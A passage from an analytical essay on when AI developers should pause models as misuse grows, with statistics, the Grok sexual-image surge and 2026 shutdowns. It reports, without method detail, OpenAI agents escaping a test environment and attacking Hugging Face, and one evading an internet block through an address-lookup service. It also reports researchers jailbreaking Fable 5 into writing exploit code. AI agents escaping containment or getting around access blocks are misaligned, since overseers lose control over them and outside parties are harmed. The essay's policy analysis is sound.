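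Suppose a developer normally records 10 incidents a week and chooses k = 14 and h = 7. If it then records 16, 17 and 18 incidents, the sum goes from 2 to 5 to 9, and the alarm sounds in the third week. A rule that triggered only when a single week reached 20 incidents would have missed this rise. If incidents are independent, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every seven years, compared with once every five and a half years for the simpler rule.

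Clustering removes much of this advantage. If the variance is three times as large, unusually high single weeks alone would set off the CUSUM more than twice a year. The developer should therefore choose k and h from its own past counts, preferably from a long period when misuse was steady. It also has to update the normal level as its user base grows, or ordinary growth in use will eventually cause an alarm. That alarm would reflect a real increase in harm, but not the sudden change that a CUSUM is meant to detect.

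A CUSUM can show that misuse has risen, but not whether it will keep doubling, so it is better suited to triggering an urgent investigation than a pause.

### The cost of each mistake

How sure a developer should be before it pauses depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of a needless pause, M the cost of failing to pause when growth is real, and p the probability that it is real. The expected cost of pausing is (1 − p) · C, and the expected cost of not pausing is p · M. Pausing is the cheaper choice when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · C, which means

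p > C / (C + M)

If a missed pause is nine times as bad as a needless one, the developer should pause once growth is more than 10% likely to be real. If the two are equally bad, the probability should be more than 50% before the developer pauses. If a needless pause is four times as bad as a missed one, it should be more than 80%.

The probability p that a surge is real can be much lower than the confidence level of the test that detected it. Suppose real surges are under way in 2% of weeks, and a test detects 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks. In 1,000 weeks, it would detect 16 surges and give 49 false alarms, so the probability of a real surge after an alarm is 16/65, or about 25%. That is enough to justify a pause if M is more than about three times C. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also finds growth, the probability rises to 84%. A random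 sample of the developer's traffic could provide such a check.

The same formula supports a staged response like Austin's. Restricting new accounts disrupts honest users much less than withdrawing the model, so a developer can justify it on weaker evidence, provided it prevents a fair share of the harm. A developer could restrict new accounts after one alarm and pause only after the second check. The formula doesn't include the option of waiting. Another week of data may show whether to act, but if misuse doubles every 14 days, weekly incidents will rise by 41% during that week.

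C and M are both hard to measure, and the developer has an incentive to misjudge them. It bears much of the cost of a pause through lost revenue, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. If M is nine times C but the developer counts only a third of M, it will pause at a probability of 25% instead of 10%. M should also include only the harm that a pause would prevent. If most misusers would switch to another model, M is smaller and the case for pausing is weaker.

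### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. None of these versions sets a number or growth rate of misuse incidents that would start a pause.

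Anthropic had gone furthest in promising to pause. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it committed to pause training more capable models if it could not keep its safeguards up to standard. The October 2024 version also covered models already in use. If one was found to have crossed a capability threshold without the required safeguards, and no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw it and offer a less capable model instead. This is a deployment pause with a condition set in advance, although the condition concerns the model's capabilities rather than the number of misuse incidents.

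In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also expected that if it paused, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do.

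Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, so a promise that depends on what competitors do offers little protection. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. A trigger based on incident counts would partly address this concern, because it gives a definite date for action even when incidents rise gradually.

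Anthropic's reasoning is more persuasive for a training pause than for a deployment pause. A developer that withdraws one model for four weeks to repair a safeguard can continue its research and train the next model. It would lose revenue and perhaps customers, but it wouldn't necessarily fall far behind. But a developer that has just given up a broader promise to pause may be reluctant to make a narrower one, especially if its competitors have made none.

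### A count the developer controls

The developer runs the detectors, employs the investigators and decides what counts as an incident. If a high count would force it to withdraw a profitable model, it can keep the count low by looking less carefully. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if a manager decides that hiring more investigators can wait. A careful developer could also pause more often than a careless one with the same amount of misuse.

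Israel's plan faced a similar problem, because a town could report fewer cases by testing fewer people. For this reason, Gamzu, the official in charge of the country's coronavirus response, called the share of positive tests the most important part of the score, according to Ynetnews. A mayor who wanted a better score had to get even people with mild symptoms tested. A developer could similarly set a minimum number of sessions to review each week and treat any shortfall as a reason for an outside inspection.

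A random sample offers a stronger safeguard, because reviewing more sessions then makes the estimate more precise without raising it on average. The developer can also compare the threshold with the upper end of the estimate's 95% interval, so that reviewing fewer sessions makes a pause more likely. If a sample contains 10 incidents, the upper end is about 18. If the developer reviews only half as many sessions and finds 5 incidents, its estimate for the full sample is still 10, but the upper end rises to about 23.

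Reviewers could still classify doubtful cases as harmless. An outside auditor could check some of their decisions, including decisions to clear a session, and compare the results with reports from victims and police. The auditor would need access to private conversations, which many users would dislike, and could still overlook misuse that looks like ordinary work.

Outsiders might also try to push the count up. A competitor or a hostile government could open hundreds of accounts and misuse them conspicuously to force a pause. Counting operations instead of accounts would make this harder but would lengthen the delay, because investigators would first have to link the accounts.

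### A catastrophe before any trend

A growth-based trigger can't prevent a disaster that comes before growth is visible. One person might use a model to help release a dangerous pathogen in a week when the developer records its usual 10 incidents. The absence of earlier disasters would have been little reassurance. If none of 1,000 recorded incidents was catastrophic, the true share of catastrophic incidents could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

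The objection is weaker if catastrophes are a small, constant share of all misuse, because slowing ordinary misuse would then also reduce the risk of a disaster. Suppose one incident in 10,000 is catastrophic. In the earlier example, where misuse doubles every 14 days, 13 weeks without a pause would bring 2,161 incidents and a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe. If a pause began after 362 incidents and stopped the rest, the chance would fall to about 4%.

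But there is little reason to expect the share to be constant. Someone planning a biological attack probably has different skills and motives from someone running a phishing scam, and may take more care to avoid detection. A surge in phishing would then be almost no guide to the risk of an attack, and a month with little phishing would be no evidence that the risk was low.

For these risks, a developer needs triggers that don't depend on a trend. The thresholds in the existing safety policies serve this purpose, because they require safeguards before anyone has misused the model. A developer could also commit to pausing immediately after a single confirmed incident of a specified kind, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, while investigators find out how it happened. Because there are too few cases to estimate a growth rate, this rule has to be based on the severity of the incident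 and whether the same safeguard could fail again.

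## The pause and what it can stop

The argument's fifth premise is that a pause slows the growth of misuse as a whole. A lockdown slows a disease because it reduces contacts across an entire population. But a deployment pause withdraws only one developer's model, so misusers can switch to another. The effect of a pause depends on how much misuse took place on the paused model and how much of it moves to other models.

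### How much misuse a pause removes

The earlier SIR example has a transmission rate of 0.43 and a recovery rate of 0.2 per day. If a lockdown cuts contacts by 70%, the transmission rate falls to 0.13 and the growth rate to −0.07. Infections then halve about every ten days while the lockdown lasts.

For a pause, let s be the share of all misuse incidents that involve the paused model, and m the share of its misusers who move to another one. If they cause as many incidents there as before, the total falls by

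s · (1 − m)

If the model accounts for 30% of incidents and half of its misusers move elsewhere, the total falls by 0.3 · 0.5, or 15%. The remaining 85% keeps growing at the old rate, so the total is back where it started after

t = doubling time · log2(1 / (1 − s(1 − m)))

With a doubling time of 60 days, that is 60 · 0.234, or about 14 days. With a doubling time of 14 days, it is just over three days. The table gives the number of days for other cases, all with a 60-day doubling time.

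| Share of incidents on the paused model | Nobody moves | Half move | Nine in ten move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| 60% | 79 | 31 | 5 |
| 90% | 199 | 52 | 8 |

The pause still helps somewhat after the total has recovered, because misuse stays 15% lower than it would otherwise be. Starting from 100 incidents a week, a four-week pause would prevent about 70 of the 470 incidents expected in that time. That may be an overestimate, since some misusers who don't move elsewhere will wait until the model is available again.

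A developer's own count can't measure this overall effect, so an outside source is needed, such as reports from victims or police. A 15% fall is also hard to detect. Even if incidents were independent and misuse otherwise steady, the difference would reach the usual 95% standard only with about 320 reports before the pause and 270 in an equal period during it.

### When a pause would do more

A pause is far more effective if the paused model alone drives the growth. Suppose there are 100 incidents a week. The 70 on other models are steady, while the 30 on one developer's model double every 14 days. Without a pause, that model would account for 480 incidents a week after eight weeks, and the total would be 550. If the developer pauses the model and half of its misusers move to other models, where their incidents stay steady, the total drops to 85 a week and stays there. The pause therefore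 reduces weekly incidents by 15% at first and by about 85% at week eight, compared with not pausing.

If the growth does follow the misusers, their 15 incidents a week become 240 and the total reaches 310. Whether it follows them depends on why misuse was growing. A jailbreak that works on only one model stops spreading when that model is gone, because nobody can use it or usefully teach it. In that case a pause acts much like a lockdown. If a jailbreak also works on five other models, people can keep teaching it.

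Before pausing, a developer can investigate this by trying the technique on other widely available models. It can also check whether the rising incidents depend on a feature that competitors lack.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had such a feature in January 2026. xAI also owns the social network X, where users can ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph and the result appears as a public post. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making a sexualised fake of a real person used to require finding a suitable tool, obtaining pictures of the person, generating the image in private and then distributing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply.

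xAI introduced image editing in December 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and requests to undress people in photographs poured in. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, a 14-fold rise.

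Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, working for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample. AI Forensics published the third estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, while the surge was still under way.

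| Source | Images examined | What counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January, some reviewed by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

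Sampling error explains almost none of the disagreement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which it scaled up to a total of 4.6 million images. The sampling error on a share of that size is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images, but the two totals differ by more than a million. The Center covered a slightly longer period, included men and children, and classed anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics found that 81% of its images of people in minimal attire showed people presenting as women, which is 43% of all the images it examined and close to the New York Times figure.

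The Center's estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Those scale up to an estimate of more than 23,000 images, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

None of these totals is a count of misuse incidents. Some users may have asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves, and a person in swimwear isn't necessarily a victim. But only an enormous error would change the conclusion that the misuse was widespread and had grown very quickly.

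### What the restrictions on Grok achieved

X restricted Grok twice within a week. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. On 14 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), it barred all users from asking the account for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where users could continue in private.

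Fontana and colleagues measured what was left on X from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok, and about 50,000 of these contained a generated image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, which is 3.05% of the conversations with a retrievable image. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94%.

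The 41% and 65% figures aren't comparable with the later 3%, because Fontana's team counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled, and counted conversations instead of single images. They also sampled a roughly fixed number of conversations a day, so their data can't show how many images Grok was producing in total. The restrictions clearly reduced the volume, but nobody has published a figure for how much abuse they prevented.

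The remaining abuse was neither growing steadily nor dying out. On most days the share was in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%. A trigger based on growth alone would never have fired, although the sample contained about 41 confirmed cases a day.

Users may also have switched to different requests on the same model. Only 5% of the abusive conversations asked for swimwear, the kind of image that caused the outcry in January. Over half asked for another sexualised outfit, and 42% asked Grok to remove clothing or expose more of the body. Without the same breakdown for January, we can't be certain that the ban on bikinis caused this pattern, but we would expect it if users had learned which requests still worked.

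### When a trigger would have fired

The surge was so large that it would have been easy to measure. Grok's account posted about 35,000 images a day before 31 December and averaged 489,000 a day afterwards. A daily check that required two days at double the normal level would probably have fired by the morning of 2 January. The New York Times estimated that the account posted 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, or 200,000 a day. At that rate, about 1.4 million of them came after the point when the rule would have fired.

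A rule that compared calendar weeks would have been triggered on Monday 5 January. If images were spread evenly over the nine days, the week ending 4 January had about ten times the normal number. Even if only a quarter of the 4.4 million images appeared in the first five days, the weekly total would have risen almost five-fold. Acting that Monday morning could have prevented about 800,000 sexualised images, assuming an even daily volume and a restriction that worked immediately, without users moving to the Grok app.

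A more cautious rule that required two successive weekly rises would have triggered a pause on 12 January at the earliest, four days after X restricted the feature. Waiting for a second rise makes sense when the weekly count is 10 or 20, but it is unnecessary when the count is in the hundreds of thousands.

As with Japan's breach reports, two totals can't show whether the volume doubled steadily or jumped all at once. Since Musk's post set off the surge, a jump is quite plausible, and a forecast of continued doubling could have been badly wrong. But X didn't need a forecast, because the number of images was already high enough to justify action.

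The raw number of images also includes harmless use, so a popular new feature would have raised it too. xAI could have avoided this problem by checking a random sample of 1,000 images each day. If 41% of them were sexualised, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Multiplying that share by the day's total would have given a usable estimate of misuse from the first day. An outside group did a similar analysis by 5 January, three days before the first restriction.

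Grok is probably close to the best case for the fifth premise. Much of the growth depended on one new feature, and few people who made such an image on a whim would have looked for a specialised website instead. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, the best-known forum for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. But stopping this surge required withdrawing only image editing, so millions of people could have kept asking Grok questions.

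### The shutdown, pauses and delay of 2026

AI companies stopped a model or its training at least four times between June and November 2026.

| Event | Cause | What stopped | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | All access to both models | 19 days for Fable 5 | An end to the US government's export controls |
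| OpenAI, July | AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company | Some training, and research runs with access to code or the internet | About two weeks, longer for the largest run | New security controls for each type of work |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got around a block on internet access | Training and use of the most capable models | 11 days | A repaired gap and further adversarial testing |
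| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No specific incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | January at the earliest |

Only the June shutdown was a deployment pause. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They had the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

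On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and didn't specify the national security concern, according to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026). Nobody had agreed beforehand what would cause such an order or what would end it.

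During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Public access returned the next day.

OpenAI's pauses came after models acted on their own. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, thousands of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused only some aspects of training. OpenAI said it stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each type of work could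 safely resume. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, after the two-week pause had ended, according to *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (eWeek, 2026).

The new controls failed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a service that looks up internet addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). The company did not announce this until three weeks later, after it had tightened security and barred internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

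As a precaution, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights against theft, and that it reassigned more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety-related work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) both report that no security incident prompted the delay. Existing Claude models stayed available.

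None of the four followed a rising count of misuse incidents. The June shutdown was prompted by a single report of bypassed safeguards, which came from researchers rather than victims of an attack. OpenAI acted on what its own models had done. The restriction of Grok came closest to a response to growing misuse, but it followed a public outcry and investigations in several countries, not a count passing an agreed level. There is therefore no real case of a growth-based deployment pause to show how well one works.

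OpenAI's two pauses illustrate a good restart condition. The company had to find the fault, repair it and test the repair, which is more useful than waiting a fixed number of days. The second escape came less than two months after the first pause began, so even a sensible condition can fail if the tests aren't thorough enough.

### Where misusers can go

The Fable 5 shutdown also provides a rare direct test of whether other models can substitute for a withdrawn one. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had never withdrawn. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Someone who wanted this particular help could therefore have got it from another model throughout the 19-day shutdown.

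Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, and the tests covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. Another jailbreak might have unlocked a capability that no other model had. But if the results are right, m was close to 1 for this technique, and the shutdown prevented almost none of the behaviour that the report had described.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity. One of the four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond widely available tools. If weaker models can do the same thing, the score is low. This is in effect a test for substitution that a developer could apply before withdrawing a model. The other criteria are the range of attacks a jailbreak makes possible, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique.

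Websites that share sexual deepfakes show how misusers respond when a major service disappears. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images without consent. MrDeepfakes closed a week later, after a service provider dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared weekly activity on three other forums with an estimate of what it would have been without the law and the closure. The estimate was based on other kinds of pornography on the same forums, which both events should have affected much less.

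Deepfake activity on all three forums stayed at or above the estimate. Posts and requests increased, and in some cases new contributors appeared. The researchers concluded that the law and the closure had mainly moved the activity elsewhere.

That is good evidence that substitution happens, but it doesn't give a value for m. The study doesn't compare the activity lost on MrDeepfakes with the gains elsewhere, so total activity could still have fallen. Better AI tools may also have increased deepfakes faster than other pornography, regardless of what happened to MrDeepfakes. On one forum the rise began before the House vote, which fits that explanation, though some users may have anticipated the law. People also keep their image-making tools when a website closes, but they have to find another model if they lose the one they use.

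Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to remove because anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware, and their developers can't withdraw the copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

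These gaps limit how long a pause can keep an ability out of reach. If open models are six months behind, a developer that withdraws a model on the day of its release denies misusers its newest abilities for about six months. If the developer waits four months, the pause denies them those abilities for only about two. The pause may not hinder ordinary phishing or simple malware at all, since older models can already help with both. A benchmark gap is only a rough guide, because an open model may catch up sooner on one task than on another, and running a large one takes money and skill.

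Attackers are already using these alternatives. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) adds that the agency saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks, but no new kinds of attack. Japan's rise in reported breaches came at about the same time, though nobody knows which models were involved. A pause would cut off customers of a reseller who offered only the paused model, but a reseller with accounts at several developers could offer another model the same day.

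For attacks like these, the opening calculation's assumption that 50% of misusers move elsewhere is probably too low. If nine in ten misusers of a model with 30% of incidents moved, a pause would reduce total incidents by only 3%. A much smaller share may move when the abuse depends on an unusually convenient feature, as on X. A developer should estimate m separately for each kind of misuse.

### The cost to honest users and defenders

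Honest users can switch models too, which makes a pause less disruptive for many of them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails can use another for a few weeks. A company that has built a product around one model may need much longer to adapt and test its software, and a short pause could end before that work is done.

Security teams lose more from a pause. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had given it only to trusted partners. The shutdown left those defenders without it for at least two weeks. Attackers lost little unless they had stolen a partner's access, because they weren't supposed to have the model. Defenders may also need a model most during the wave of attacks that prompts a pause. A developer could reduce this harm by keeping access open for organisations whose identity it has already checked.

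Bringing a model back can also have a continuing drawback. Anthropic's new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company had already set its safeguards to block many requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user gets a response from a less capable model.

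### Narrower measures

That arrangement could replace many pauses. If one technique or one type of request accounts for most of the growth, the developer can block it or send it to a weaker model and keep everything else available. Anthropic could have avoided the 19-day shutdown if it had been able to train its classifier while the model stayed available. That might not have been safe, because nobody knew for certain on 12 June what else the jailbreak could unlock.

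Restricting one feature works well when that feature drives the misuse, but a developer can easily draw the limits too narrowly, as the Grok case shows. X's rules restricted revealing clothing, which still allowed leotards, and the rules didn't cover the app. In three-quarters of the abusive conversations that Fontana's team found, users combined two or more kinds of change, such as opening a shirt, altering the pose and then making the fabric transparent. The team argues that a safeguard has to examine the whole conversation and its images, because each edit can look innocent by itself.

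Bans can also prevent many cases when a few people cause much of the harm. The 1,526 abusive cases involved 839 users, or about 4% of everyone in the sample who had requested an image. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 who offended more than once accounted for 56%. If X had banned each user after their first case, there would have been 839 cases, 45% fewer. That is three times the reduction in the opening example of a pause, and it would have left the other 96% of users alone. The 45% is an upper limit, because detection takes time and a banned user can open another account. X would also have to find each case, which Fontana's team did with an AI model and a good deal of human review.

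A developer can also restrict a model before its public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company suspended internal access to a model designed for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. The company used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This case concerned a misbehaving model, but the same approach would suit misuse. A developer that first offers a risky feature to a few thousand users can withdraw it before many people depend on it.

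A full pause is still the better choice when the developer does not know which feature or technique is responsible, when new versions of a jailbreak appear faster than the developer can block them, or when the possible harm is so severe that even a few failures are unacceptable. In the first two situations, the pause gives investigators time to find a lasting fix.

### Pausing alone or together

Much of the public debate is about pausing AI development. In that debate, the substitution objection concerns countries and companies rather than individual misusers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

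Amodei's alternative is to go more slowly. Proposed legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. It would also let the government block the release or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new and much more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

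The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so a lasting slowdown needs an international agreement. An early pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

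Both sides accept that a long pause by one country is risky if others don't pause. They disagree about whether an early pause would make an agreement more likely, and about how much a domestic slowdown could improve safety. Past outbreaks offer no direct evidence on either point, because controlling a virus doesn't involve negotiating with it.

Lifland's group also estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay. According to its model, starting one pretraining run six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait before using each new model for research, if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.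 These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they show that a pause can gain much more or less time than it lasts.

Amodei also argues that a company has reason to act alone, because candidates who join Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. If pauses spread in the same way, one developer's example could raise the share of misuse that pauses cover. But the evidence concerns recruitment, and a competitor that gains customers during another developer's pause has an obvious reason not to copy it.

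*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they understand the danger and have adequate safeguards. The scheme could be voluntary, rest on an agreement between developers or a shared auditor, or become a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett warn that competitors who agree to hold back a product could violate antitrust law, a risk that a legal requirement would largely avoid.

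The scheme uses capability tests as its trigger, but developers could extend it to misuse. Suppose the companies that join account for 85% of incidents and half of their misusers move to open models. A joint pause would reduce misuse by 42.5%, and with a 60-day doubling time, misuse would take 48 days to return to its earlier level instead of 14. The burden on honest users would rise even more steeply, because they would lose nearly every leading model at once and could no longer switch to a competitor.

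Developers could get part of the benefit without withdrawing any products by coordinating repairs. If one of them discovers that a jailbreak is spreading, it can warn the others privately, and each can block the technique on its own models. This would lower m, because misusers who leave the first model would find that the technique no longer works on the next one. The repairs would not reach open models that people have already downloaded.
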